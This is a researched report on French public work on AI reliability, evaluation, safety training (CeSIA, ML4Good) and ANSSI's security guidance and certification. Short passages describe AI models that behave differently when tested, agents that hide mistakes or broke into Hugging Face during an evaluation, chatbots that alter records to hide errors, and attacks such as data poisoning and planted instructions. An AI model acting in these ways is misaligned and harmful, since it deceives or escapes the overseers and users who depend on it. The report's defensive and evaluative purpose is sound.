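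Even a perfect verifier would need a requirement to check. For the train, the requirement was "y is at least 0.3". Nobody can write a comparable formula for "does not help anyone make a biological weapon" or "does not mislead its user". I expect this problem to outlast the shortage of computing power.

FRAIME, a joint project of Inria's Rennes centre and Mitsubishi Electric's European research laboratory, checks what an AI model produces. The project began in September 2025, according to Inria's *Améliorer mutuellement IA et méthodes formelles pour concevoir des systèmes fiables* (2026). It aims to attach mathematically proven guarantees to AI results and to use AI to make proof software more efficient. For instance, if a language model writes a program to sort a list, a proof tool can check that the program's output is always in order and contains the same items as the input, regardless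 of how the model came up with the program. This could be very useful for industrial code, but it requires a precise specification, so it does little for a chatbot that gives advice.

### The national research programme on AI

The largest public programme in this area is the PEPR IA, which CEA, Inria and CNRS, the national scientific research centre, run together. It has 73 million euros over six years from the state investment plan France 2030, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). The money supports nine projects and more than 50 teams. An even split would give each team about 240,000 euros a year, enough for a few doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

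One of the programme's three themes covers trustworthy AI and distributed AI, in which several machines train or run a system together. The theme includes robustness, confidentiality and security, and its teams are supposed to produce methods for making systems reliable, evaluating them and qualifying them under the regulations. One of the nine projects, SAIF, applies formal methods to machine learning. The other two themes are AI that needs little energy or runs inside devices, and the mathematical foundations of AI. Some projects span more than one theme. Inria describes SHARP, for example, as a project on frugal learning algorithms that also uses mathematics to control how well they withstand modelling errors.

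Timing partly explains why the programme has so little to do with dangerous capabilities. The three organisations received their instructions on 14 December 2022 and had two months to set up a programme, according to LRI's *PEPR IA*. ChatGPT had been released two weeks earlier, and the Bletchley Park summit took place almost a year later. But the programme did not start until March 2024, so its leaders had time to add a project on the risks of general-purpose models.

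Its stated purpose also differed. Bruno Bonnell, the head of France 2030, said at the launch that the themes were chosen for competitive advantages that could give France a lead. CNRS begins with sovereignty and industrial competitiveness, though it also mentions making AI safer, fairer and less wasteful. By the standard of competitive advantage, reliable AI for aircraft was a sensible choice because France has an aircraft industry that could use it, while research on whether a model might deceive its users had no obvious French customer in 2022.

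### Auditing algorithms from outside

Inria has also studied systems whose code is private. Its RegalIA project, launched in 2020 and led by Benoît Rottembourg, develops software, data and methods for determining how the algorithms of platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb behave, particularly in setting prices and ranking offers. According to Inria, public bodies including the Cour des comptes have asked for its expertise, and it works with PEReN.

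An outside audit of this kind resembles a controlled experiment. Suppose a regulator suspects a hotel site of showing higher prices to people who use phones. The auditors make 200 pairs of searches, one from a phone and one from a laptop, for the same room at the same moment. The prices are identical in 170 pairs. The phone price is higher in 24 of the other 30 and lower in six. If the device made no difference, each of those 30 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.4 times in 1,000. The auditors can reasonably conclude that the site treats the two devices differently. They can't tell whether anyone intended this, since the site might be running a promotion for laptop users.

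Much of this also applies to a language model behind a paid interface. Auditors can change one detail of a prompt, such as the user's apparent nationality, and compare the answers. The owner can still change the system during the audit, or recognise the auditors' accounts and treat them differently. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would create a similar problem without any decision by its owner. Medical advice is also harder to compare than prices. An audit of ordinary use would also probably miss a rare and dangerous capability, which evaluators have to look for deliberately.

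### Inria's evaluation programme

In May 2024 Inria and LNE signed an agreement to set up an AI evaluation programme, with a centre for research, experiments and checks on AI systems. LNE said in *AI* (2024) that the resulting methods and tools would help to implement the AI Act and would support France's international work. Inria announced the programme, "Évaluation de l'IA", on 22 September 2026, and its 13.5 million euros come from France 2030, according to LaLIST.

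Early in 2025, Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI and one of the directors of the PEPR IA, had explained why Inria wanted such a programme. He said that many teams around the world were studying evaluation but that nobody had organised the work. He added that new models were coming out every month, and that researchers could not tell companies or the public whether and how to use them without evaluating their risks and limits. He also presented Inria as a neutral institution that could work with everyone.

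INESIA's plans included general-purpose models, but Fabien Le Voyer, Inria's director for the AI programme, said that it would cover the whole range of systems regulated by the AI Act, not only generative or advanced ones. He referred to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. A research programme built around those articles would have a lot of work to do on recruitment software and medical devices before it reached models that could help with hacking.

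In early 2025 Inria was also preparing a public ranking of language models by their performance in French, with LNE, the government's AI coordination office, the computing agency GENCI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. One of the tests was to use questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. The ranking would help a French ministry choose a chatbot, because most well-known tests are in English, but a high score for schoolwork in French is not evidence that a model is safe.

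Since then, Inria's leaders have put more emphasis on the dangers of advanced models. Bruno Sportisse told journalists in late 2026 that few experts had expected systemic risks to grow so quickly, and Alliancy quoted him calling the change in public research "a real repositioning" and a "lasting priority". The programme could become the main public funder of French work on these risks, or it could pay for better tests of industrial products under a broader name. Either would fit its stated subject, the security and reliability of AI systems. The first projects it funds should show which direction it has taken, especially if they include attempts to elicit dangerous capabilities or to detect a model that behaves differently under test.

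### Industrial reliability and frontier risks

Most of this public research is about industrial reliability. The work in Toulouse, Confiance.ai, CEA-List's two tools and the trustworthy AI theme of the PEPR IA all address whether a product with a known purpose will keep working when conditions change or someone interferes with it. This research is valuable in its own right because a vision system that misses a pedestrian can kill someone today, while some frontier risks may never materialise.

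Some of this research also applies to frontier models. A prompt that gets a model past its safeguards is an adversarial input, much like the altered images that PyRAT deals with, and researchers with years of experience in one will understand the other quickly. Work on explaining how networks reach their outputs could help detect misleading behaviour. But reliability researchers take the designer's goal as given and try to make sure the system meets it. Their work is less useful when a model does exactly what a malicious user asks, or when training has produced a goal the designer did not want.

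French institutions have started to pay attention to more autonomous systems. Inria (2026) published a policy paper on AI agents in July, with nine recommendations for decision-makers, which contributed to the discussions of a G7 working group under the French presidency. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, CEA published *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026), in which Cédric Gouy-Pailler, head of CEA-List's AI programme, explained what the incident revealed about how these models work. Both publications are useful, but neither replaces experiments on the models. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its February 2026 conference in Paris, but the location means little for French research, since foreign researchers can present their work there as easily as French ones.

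Industrial research is also still growing. In November 2026 the IT company Atos and Inria signed a renewable five-year partnership covering robotics, systems of cooperating agents, and the reliability and explainability of AI. Atos (2026) presented it as a way to turn research into sovereign industrial products. The plans include joint research teams, industrial chairs and doctoral supervision. Young researchers therefore have several routes to a post making AI agents reliable for companies, but far fewer to one studying whether an agent would hide its mistakes from the company using it, unless Inria's evaluation programme creates more.

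## EffiSciences, CeSIA and the training of safety researchers

The écoles normales supérieures (ENS) are small, very selective state schools that train many of France's researchers. In January 2022, students and young scientists connected to these schools founded EffiSciences, a nonprofit meant to get researchers working on the most serious problems of the century. It called this *recherche impliquée*, roughly "engaged research", and chose climate change, biological risks and AI safety as its subjects. One of the founders, Jérémy Andréoletti, is a computational biologist at the ENS in Paris. Another, Siméon Campos, later moved to the nonprofit SaferAI.

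EffiSciences reached some of its first audiences through sessions scheduled in the schools' timetables. At ENS de Lyon in 2023, students heard a 45-minute introduction to engaged research, chose a 90-minute session on one of the three subjects, and could then attend a lecture by the philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy on the foundations of engaged research.

The head of the AI unit was Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had studied machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay and interned at Inria. The unit's first report was *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Segerie and Berthet, 2023). By then EffiSciences had four employees and about 20 volunteers, and the AI unit had reached 700 students in a year. Two hackathons drew about 150 students, but only three became highly involved in AI safety, and Dana and colleagues thought the events took too much time and money (about 12,000 euros). Residential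 bootcamps worked best, while small groups that studied on their own soon stopped meeting.

In March 2024 this work moved to a new organization, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA). Segerie and Alexandre Variengien were among its founders. When CeSIA announced its launch late that year, it had eight employees, three freelancers and many volunteers.

CeSIA has hardly grown since. Segerie (2026) says his team has seven people, though its work now includes tests of AI safeguards, opinion polling and an international campaign for limits on AI. In May 2026 CeSIA (2026) advertised three more posts, in policy analysis, communications and operations, but none for a researcher or a teacher. A separate organization, directed by Nia Gardner, now runs the bootcamps.

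### The ML4Good bootcamps

ML4Good, short for "Machine Learning for Good", began in 2022 as a ten-day course in a rented country lodge, with two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. For the first few days, the trainees programmed for about seven hours a day. They learned the basics of PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, then built from scratch a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Next they learned some reinforcement learning (training by reward) and interpretability (trying to work out from a network's internals how it reaches its answers). In the evenings they discussed the literature on AI risk, and towards the end of the course they did small projects of their own.

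The course now lasts eight days. The technical version still involves a lot of programming, but it also includes sessions on testing models and on regulation, an afternoon for reviewing the literature, and a two-and-a-half-day project. The last days include career planning and individual mentoring, according to ML4Good. A second version is for people who want to work in policy, strategy or communications.

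Carolina Oliveira, then on the staff, described the selection process to Gergő Gaspar. A typical bootcamp attracts 130 to 150 written applications. Staff interview about 40 applicants for 15 minutes each and accept about 20. They added the interview because language models had made it easy to fake enthusiasm in writing. They consider technical background but give more weight to motivation and plans. Accepted applicants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation.

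Participants pay only for their travel. An average bootcamp costs about 30,000 euros, or 1,500 per person, mostly for teachers and other staff. For the 12 bootcamps in the year Oliveira described, the total would be about 360,000 euros.

Segerie says that organizers have repeated the programme more than 20 times, in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and Brazil have hosted editions, and ML4Good announced others for Canada and South Africa in spring 2026. France is still a favourite location, with three of the four European bootcamps that ML4Good (2026) scheduled for September and October 2026. But the teaching is in English and applicants come from all over Europe, so a bootcamp in France may train very few people who intend to work there.

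### The university courses and the textbook

The Turing Seminar, which Segerie also leads, does more to reach students already in French research. It counts towards a degree at ENS Ulm in Paris and in the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. CeSIA calls it the only accredited course in France on the safety of general-purpose AI.

In its first year, the seminar had ten two-hour sessions. It began with what the best AI systems could do, then covered how they might cause serious harm, and ended with interpretability in image and language models. Segerie had prepared about 1,000 slides, and some sessions also included discussions and exercises. Forty students attended across three courses. Five of them then wanted further training, and two planned to teach the course the following year.

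*Results from the Turing Seminar Hackathon* describes a wide range of student projects. One student applied the logit lens to an image model and found that it worked without difficulty. This technique shows what a network would output if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Another student summarised the debate over European rules for large models, and one group wrote a short story about a deceptive AI that transforms the world. These were exercises for beginners, and the course is valuable more for showing future researchers that the subject exists than for the projects themselves.

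*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a free online textbook. According to the project's page on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, it was written because teachers of AI safety courses had been relying on blog posts and papers that differed in style and technical depth. CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS* site combines the book with videos, courses and materials for teachers, and takes readers from the fundamentals to advanced topics. Segerie says that more than 1,000 students around the world have used it. Some may have read only one chapter, but that is still far more people than could attend the seminar in Paris.

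### Measuring the results

According to Segerie, 98% of ML4Good participants recommend the bootcamp. That is good evidence that they enjoy it, but it doesn't show whether the bootcamp changes what they do afterwards.

EffiSciences tried to measure this in 2023. Of the 36 people who had attended its first two bootcamps, it counted 16 as highly involved in AI safety. It estimated that the bootcamps would lead them to do extra work in the field over the coming months, equivalent to that of 7.4 full-time people. At about 900 euros per participant, that comes to roughly 4,400 euros for each full-time person gained. Even if the estimate was double the true figure, the cost would be well below a year's pay for a doctoral student.

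But the estimate came from the organizers, who were raising money at the time, and they defined involvement generously, counting people who were still studying or writing blog posts as well as those doing internships or policy work.

The larger difficulty is that many participants might have entered the field anyway. ML4Good asks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as an introductory course or extensive reading, and then picks the most motivated. A participant in the British bootcamp of March 2024 wrote in *Experience Report ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* that one reason for applying was to meet more people in Europe who cared about AI safety. If someone like that later gets a job in the field, it may not be because of the bootcamp.

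A comparison group would help show whether ML4Good's bootcamps lead people into AI safety. ML4Good could draw lots among the 40 people it interviews for each bootcamp, admit 20 and follow all 40 for two years. One bootcamp would be too small a sample. If nine of the 20 participants entered the field and only five of the 20 others did, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29. Over 12 bootcamps the margin would shrink to about eight points, enough to confirm an effect of that size. But ML4Good would have to turn away some of the best candidates, which is hard to accept for an organization that thinks time is short. Limiting the lottery to borderline candidates would reduce this problem, but it would take longer to produce a clear result.

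Segerie also says that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. Twenty-odd bootcamps of about 20 people each add up to somewhat more than 400 participants. Even 200 career changes would be nearly half of that total, unless many of those people came through CeSIA's other activities. That share is close to the 44% that EffiSciences counted as highly involved in 2023, so "careers" may have a similarly broad meaning.

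### Foreign donors and effective altruism

CeSIA's largest funders at its launch were private and foreign. They included the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, Longview Philanthropy in London, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a new Swedish foundation that CeSIA did not name. Most of the money for the textbook came from Ryan Kidd, who distributes grants through Manifund, and the Atlas site also credits Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended a $9,600 grant for EffiSciences to encourage students to do research related to existential risks. The main public funder was the European Union, whose Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the bootcamps.

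Several of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how money and careers can do the most good and counts AI among the greatest dangers. The training also has ties to the movement. Andréoletti helped start an effective altruism group at his school, and former ML4Good participants held a reunion at the movement's London conference in 2026.

Critics usually say that a few wealthy, like-minded donors are deciding which problems young researchers work on, and that speculative disasters then draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Broi (2026), in *Effective Altruism*, an article for the French journal Futuribles, wrote that the movement had gained a real capacity in some areas to direct money and influence research agendas. Orlowski (2026), in *L'opium des puissants*, an article for the French magazine Causeur,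 was much harsher, mocking the movement's ethics as a morality of spreadsheets that has given technology gurus influence over heads of state.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher at Sorbonne University who once chaired the CNRS ethics committee, raises the objection on scientific grounds. He spoke at a Paris event on the movement, ICP's *Longtermisme, altruisme efficace et transhumanisme*. In his 2017 book *Le mythe de la Singularité*, he had argued that predictions of machines escaping human control lacked a scientific basis.

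French critics seem to have targeted the movement or its ideas rather than CeSIA. Criticism is harsher in the United States, where David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called organizations tied to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

In Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Il faut bien avoir à l’esprit que les IA ne sont pas…*, CeSIA's Segerie said that AI poses many "existing and emerging" risks, and sorted them into malicious use, alignment problems and systemic risks. CeSIA says that in its presentations it prefers demonstrated failures to theoretical arguments. EffiSciences described AI ethics and AI safety as complementary and called for joint research, while acknowledging that ethics was much better established in French universities.

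The critics are right that the training puts catastrophic risks ahead of present harms. ML4Good advertises for people who want to reduce "catastrophic and existential AI risk", and someone mainly concerned about biased recruitment software would find little there. It is less clear that this reduces work on present harms. French universities were already studying AI ethics, and EffiSciences' donors would probably not have funded that work instead. Some of the risks also look less speculative than they did in 2022, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

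The concentration of funding is a more serious problem. Much of this training could disappear within a year or two if a handful of like-minded donors lost interest. An organization that depends on these donors also has an incentive not to conclude that the risk they care most about is exaggerated. Public contracts could reduce that dependence. CeSIA now belongs to a consortium that evaluates the risk of harmful manipulation for the EU's AI Office from 2026 to 2028.

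### Finding work in France

In 2023 EffiSciences found that training students was easier than placing them. Many could not get a first internship in AI safety, which made it hard to go on to research. Many of the strongest students in the Turing Seminar wanted to stay in France for their internships but found nothing relevant. EffiSciences took on one research intern, planned to offer more internships and looked into opening a laboratory at a Paris university.

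There are more employers now. Former bootcamp participants work at CeSIA, SaferAI and Mistral, and people from the same circle have founded companies that test models. But most of the other employers that Segerie and ML4Good name are abroad: Britain's AI Security Institute, the European Commission, the MATS research programme and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organization in Montreal. Neither Segerie nor ML4Good lists INESIA or any of its four members as an employer.

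These lists are advertisements, so they favour famous names and may leave out someone at Inria or ANSSI. The bootcamps also take people from many countries, so a graduate working in London may never have lived in France. The lists therefore can't show what share of French trainees leave the country. But they suggest that in its first four years the training supplied French public bodies with very few people, if any.

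ML4Good has begun to recruit more people with work experience, partly because they are easier to place than students. This may well fill posts in London and Brussels faster, but it won't help an MVA student who wants to do a doctorate in AI safety in France and needs a laboratory that provides a supervisor and a salary.

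## ANSSI and the security of AI systems since 2024

Graduates of these courses who want to stay in France can apply to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI dates from 2009 and belongs to the SGDSN, one of the two offices that steer INESIA. It helps victims of large cyberattacks, publishes technical advice and approves security products. France keeps cyber defence separate from cyber offence, and ANSSI works only on defence. In 2025 the agency had 658 staff, with an average age of 38, and only a tenth were career civil servants, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026). Its budget that year, excluding salaries, was 44.2 million euros.

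ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* divides the agency's work on AI into three parts: protecting AI systems, using AI to protect other systems, and defending against attackers who use AI. Most of the agency's technical advice on AI concerns the first part.

### Software with extra weak points

In *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release issued after the Paris AI summit, ANSSI judged that ordinary cyberattacks were still the most credible threat to AI systems. The benefits office's chatbot, for example, runs on a server, uses third-party software libraries, and has administrators with passwords. An intruder who steals one of those passwords can read claimants' files without knowing anything about language models. ANSSI therefore wants organisations to get the usual precautions right before they address more unusual threats.

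A learned model adds weak points of its own, and ANSSI sorts the attacks on them into three families. The first is poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data or the model so that it gives wrong answers, either generally or for one chosen input. ANSSI's example is a warehouse surveillance system that has learned to treat anyone wearing a certain colour as harmless. Ordinary accuracy tests are bad at catching this. If the colour appears in one test image in 10,000, and the system gets all of those images wrong, its measured accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. ANSSI's main defence is to trace where the data came from and who has processed them. It also thinks such an attack would take a lot of preparation.

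Extraction attacks recover confidential information from a trained model, such as its parameters or training data. An attacker could steal a pharmaceutical company's vaccine formula this way. ANSSI recommends giving each person and program only the access they need, and removing or disguising personal details before training.

Evasion attacks change a model's input without altering the model itself, as when a fraudster adjusts the details of a bank transfer so that the bank's AI does not flag it. No known training method makes a model immune to these attacks, so ANSSI puts much of the defence outside the model. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025) advises organisations to match a system's autonomy to the risk and to have a person approve its actions where necessary.

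An attacker can also target a supplier, such as the developers of an open-source library or the company that trained the base model. To counter this, ANSSI recommends mapping the whole supply chain, including hardware, software, models and datasets.

Someone can also plant instructions in an outside document that a language model reads, and the model may follow them. ANSSI treats this as a danger of connecting systems, and recommends listing every connection and removing those the task doesn't require. If the chatbot can read only the file of the claimant who has logged in, a planted instruction can't make it reveal anyone else's file.

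ANSSI expected AI-specific attacks to remain less credible than ordinary ones in the near future. That seems right for poisoning but more doubtful for planted instructions, which can take little skill and become more dangerous as companies give models more tools.

### The 2024 rules and the 2025 risk analysis

ANSSI published its first set of rules in April 2024, for organisations adding language models to their existing computer systems. The introduction to *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* calls for vigilance and caution because such tools create new threats to the systems around them.

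ANSSI's most consequential rule forbids the automated use of AI for critical actions on an organisation's computer system. If an equally strict rule applied to benefits, a chatbot could draft a decision to stop a payment, but an official would have to confirm it. ANSSI also tells organisations to train a model only on data that all its users are entitled to see, because a model, unlike a database that checks users' rights, cannot reliably withhold what it learned from a record from a particular user. Its other rules are to separate training from live use, plan for running the service without AI, check any code that a model writes, and keep sensitive data out of public chatbots.

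These are recommendations, so their effect depends on who adopts them. Campus Cyber, a shared site near Paris for cybersecurity companies and public agencies, has written a guide to putting them into practice. Its steps include a formal risk analysis before training and a proper assessment of prototypes before they go into service.

ANSSI presented the risk analysis on 7 February 2025, during the summit's scientific days (ANSSI's English page wrongly gives the year as 2024). Inria, LNE, PEReN, the data protection authority CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency AMIAD helped to write it. Nineteen foreign agencies from 18 countries, including two from the Netherlands, co-signed the English version. ANSSI later wrote of 19 countries, which is correct only if it includes France. Agencies from Germany, the United Kingdom, India and South Korea signed, but none from the United States did. The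 US cybersecurity agency had issued guidelines on secure AI development with its British counterpart in 2023.

The analysis gives more attention than one might expect to how staff use AI. They may use public AI tools without telling their IT department, or rely on an automated system for so long that nobody can do the work when it fails. The analysis is slightly softer than the 2024 rules, which ANSSI wrote alone. Those rules told organisations to ban the automated use of AI for critical actions on other systems, while the checklist in the analysis tells them to "limit" it. Perhaps so many agencies could not agree on a ban, or perhaps a ban already looked unrealistic as companies began to buy AI agents.

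The signatories also asked governments to build the capacity to evaluate and certify the security of AI, using common standards. ANSSI's main attempt to do this is SEPIA, a project to work out how to certify products that contain AI.

### The crisis exercise of 11 February 2025

Four days after presenting the analysis, ANSSI used it as the basis for a crisis exercise at Campus Cyber. More than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities from 70 companies took part, with 50 facilitators and observers, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025). ANSSI held the exercise because it thought AI and cybersecurity specialists were not working together enough.

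The participants discussed two scenarios in which an attacker had compromised the supply chain of an AI system, using 11 questions as a guide. The results are therefore expert opinions and do not measure how well any real system would have withstood such an attack. ANSSI also noted that the recommendations did not bind the participants or the organisers.

Some of the recommendations, such as using two-factor authentication and dividing up the network, would apply to any computer system. Those about sharing information are more specific to AI. There are established ways to report and number flaws in ordinary software and to warn users, but the participants thought flaws in AI models were still little known and rarely shared. They asked for secure channels dedicated to AI vulnerabilities, and for public alerts that both data scientists and security staff could understand.

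Investigating an incident is also harder when AI is involved. If the benefits chatbot starts giving claimants false advice, the cause could be poisoned data, a tampered document or an ordinary error by the model, and there may be no faulty line of code to find. The participants wanted developers to design systems from the start to record the model's decisions and changes to it. ANSSI also concluded that organisations should be able to manage without the AI component for a long time, because investigators may not be able to tell quickly whether it is safe to switch back on.

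Users of open-source models, unlike customers of closed models, can examine what they are running, but the participants thought this also made them responsible for doing so. A small town hall that downloads a model is unlikely to have anyone who can examine it.

ANSSI published the scenarios and materials in English for other organisations to reuse.

### A list of ingredients for AI

A software bill of materials lists every component of a program and its version, so that companies can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Without this information, a company can't respond to a warning about a component because it doesn't know that it uses the component. When researchers found a severe flaw in the Java library Log4j in December 2021, many organisations took weeks to work out which of their products contained the library.

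In September 2025, ANSSI and other government agencies from America, Asia and Europe signed a common position on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for software in general. In November, ANSSI took over the chair of the G7's cybersecurity working group from its Canadian counterpart. The G7 then worked on a version for AI. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* is dated 13 May 2026 in ANSSI's *Publications internationales en co-portage*.

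A useful list for the benefits chatbot would have to name the base model, the data used to adapt it and the documents the chatbot searches, as well as the usual software libraries. If the base model's developer announced that someone had tampered with a particular version, the office could find out in minutes whether the chatbot was affected.

A list works less well for data than for code. A version number identifies a library exactly, but "web pages collected in 2025" could describe many different datasets. A digital fingerprint can prove that a dataset has not changed since someone recorded the fingerprint, but not that the data were sound at the time. Developers of the largest models also tend to keep their training data secret, so the training data entry may well be the vaguest on the list, even though it is the most important.

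### How France certifies a security product

Buyers of security products can't test everything themselves, but in France they can look for a certificate. ANSSI sets the rules and the evaluation method. The manufacturer hires a laboratory that ANSSI has licensed, known as a CESTI (centre for evaluating the security of information technology). The laboratory tries to break the product and writes a report, which ANSSI reviews before deciding whether to issue the certificate.

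Before testing starts, the manufacturer has to write down what the product protects, against which attackers and under what conditions. For an encrypted USB stick, the manufacturer might claim that a thief who has the stick but not the password can't read the files. The certificate applies only to the claims in this document, so if they exclude thieves with laboratory equipment, the stick isn't certified against them.

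For the lighter French certificate, the laboratory has a fixed amount of time, normally 25 working days, plus ten if the product contains encryption. For the more demanding international scheme, Common Criteria, the laboratory rates how hard a successful attack would be by giving points for the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge required. The total has to exceed what the expected attacker could manage.

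ANSSI issued 130 certifications in 2025. *La France va cesser de certifier les produits*, by Reuters journalist Marchandon, explains that French government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure must use products that ANSSI has approved, so the certificates matter commercially. ANSSI can therefore change what manufacturers build by changing what it certifies. No other member of INESIA has as much power over a product.

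### What a learned model changes

Suppose a manufacturer wants a certificate for an email filter that uses a learned model to spot malicious attachments. Even if the filter's code is flawless, some malicious attachments will get through, because every such model makes mistakes. The laboratory can't fail the filter just for having a weakness, since all such filters have them. It has to judge how much work an attacker needs to find and use one.

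Say that one altered attachment in 1,000 gets past the model. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.999^n

An attacker with 1,000 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. If the filter blocks a sender after 20 failures, the chance falls to 2%, even though the model is the same. But an attacker with 50 sender addresses can still make 1,000 attempts, and a clever one learns from each failure. The laboratory therefore has to test the whole product, including the limits around the model, and the manufacturer has to state how many attempts and addresses it assumes an attacker has.

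The description of the attacker also needs more detail. ANSSI's definition of AI security lists several kinds of access an attacker might have: only sending queries, knowing how the model was built, seeing its intermediate calculations, or changing some of its training data. A filter that easily resists an attacker who can only send queries could have no defence against one who can change the training data.

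A CESTI normally examines the product and its design documents, but these would not necessarily reveal that poisoned training data had made a model misbehave only on one rare input. The laboratory would also have to inspect the manufacturer's data and training computers, or the certificate would have to state that it does not cover this threat.

Updates may be the hardest part of certification, because a certificate covers only one version of a product. When a manufacturer corrects ordinary software, the laboratory can concentrate on the lines that changed, but retraining can alter nearly every number in a model. A malicious-attachment filter soon becomes useless without retraining, and a laboratory can't spend 25 days evaluating it every month. One solution would be to certify the retraining process and require each retrained model to withstand a fixed set of attacks. This would resemble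 LNE's certificate for development processes, with a security test added. The attacks would have to stay secret, like LNE's test data.

### The state of SEPIA

The SEPIA project, short for *sécurité des produits IA*, has to settle such questions. According to LeMagIT, ANSSI has led it since 2025, working with INESIA members Inria and LNE, and with AMIAD and the CESTI, which are outside INESIA. The project covers both AI systems in general and security products that use AI, like the email filter. The partners began by cataloguing known attacks and the defences against them. They then have to turn the catalogue into evaluations and penetration tests that outside auditors, probably approved by ANSSI, can carry out.

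Including the laboratories from the start makes sense, since they will have to apply the method within a limited time and at a price manufacturers will pay. INESIA has not published dates for SEPIA's main results.

*L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (La Lettre, August 2026) reported that ANSSI had issued a tender for an outside firm to review the SEPIA group's approach to future evaluations. It also described ANSSI as under heavy demand to assess products containing AI. The tender suggests that the group had a method worth reviewing by then but had not yet put it into regular use. An outside review is a good idea at that stage, because a mistake in the method would affect every certificate based on it. A useful reviewer would be a firm that specializes in attacking AI systems and doesn't expect to seek certification for its own products later.

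ANSSI's recent work on encryption gives some idea of how fast it can move. In March 2025 it updated its rules for approving laboratories to cover post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. It licensed the first CESTI for this work on 29 September and issued the first two certificates in October, about seven months after the new rules. But the laboratories had been evaluating encryption for decades, and the American standards agency NIST had already published standards for the new algorithms. Laboratories have neither advantage with learned models, so SEPIA will probably take longer.

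A narrower project, PANAME, is closer to producing a usable tool, an open-source library that tests whether a model has retained personal data. Companies would want this because, as Clubic's *La CNIL et l'ANSSI s'unissent pour traquer ce que l'IA retient* explains, European data protection law applies to a model that can reproduce personal data, and a developer who claims a model is exempt has to show by testing that it resists extraction. CNIL runs the project, ANSSI provides expertise on attacks, PEReN writes the software and Inria leads the scientific work. The 18-month project started in June 2025, and companies and public bodies could apply until 28 March 2026 to try the library.

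In one common test of this kind, a tester takes 1,000 personal records, half of which the model saw in training, and tries to tell from the model's behaviour which half each belongs to. Guessing would get about 500 right, and between 469 and 531 in 95% of tests, so a score of 560 would be good evidence that the model had retained something. But if the model had memorised ten people's files word for word and nothing about the others, the tester would get those ten right and about half of the remaining 990, for a total of about 505, which is well within the range expected from guessing. Auditors therefore also need to check the records the tester classified most confidently, because exposing even ten claimants is unacceptable.

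### The opinion on AI and encryption

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published four papers on post-quantum cryptography. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. People online had already begun to speculate that an AI company could break modern encryption.

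The subject was awkward for ANSSI, which had spent years urging organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography. The two products it certified in October 2025 used lattice-based cryptography. In 2027 it will begin to require protection against quantum computers in products submitted for its approval.

In an opinion published on 4 December, ANSSI concluded that the attack has no immediate practical consequences. The attack would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations, whereas the universe contains an estimated 2^256 electrons. Against the key sizes in use, it is far slower than previously known attacks.

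Cryptographers call such an attack "galactic" because it is faster than older methods only on problems too large ever to arise. For example, suppose the old attack needs 2^n steps for a key of size n, and the new one needs 2^(n/2 + 1000). The new attack is faster only when n is above 2,000. At n = 200, it needs 2^1100 steps, while the old one needs 2^200.

ANSSI nevertheless considered the attack a theoretical advance, since it used known mathematical tools in a new way that others might build on. The attack affects "structured" lattices, which have regular patterns that make encryption faster. Three NIST standards rely on these lattices. Anthropic's other three papers strengthened the case for FrodoKEM, a slower method that uses lattices without such patterns.

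ANSSI mostly repeated its earlier advice that organisations should move their sensitive systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, choose the strongest settings they can, and combine the new methods with established ones. An attacker would then have to break both the established method, which a quantum computer might defeat, and the new one, which a mathematical discovery might defeat. ANSSI also wants equipment whose encryption can be replaced during its lifetime, because it thinks quantum computers, AI or academic research will probably weaken some current methods.

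This response seems sensible and quick, but ANSSI largely relied on the technical conclusions of a group of independent cryptographers who had received the papers about two weeks before publication. Anthropic had also shared drafts with the American government, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

### Deployed systems and dangerous models

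ANSSI's approach works well for deployed systems. With a benefits chatbot, for example, one can find out what it is connected to, who can change its documents and what happens if it stops working. ANSSI also has experienced laboratories to call on and public buyers who need its approval.

Some of the rules in ANSSI's guidance would limit the damage from a misbehaving model even without an attacker. Denying the chatbot permission to edit files, for example, would stop it from altering a claimant's file to hide a mistake, just as it would stop an intruder. Researchers who study how to contain untrustworthy AI recommend many of the same measures. They also worry that a model might look for ways around the restrictions. Addressing that risk requires testing the model as a possible attacker, which ANSSI's guidance doesn't call for.

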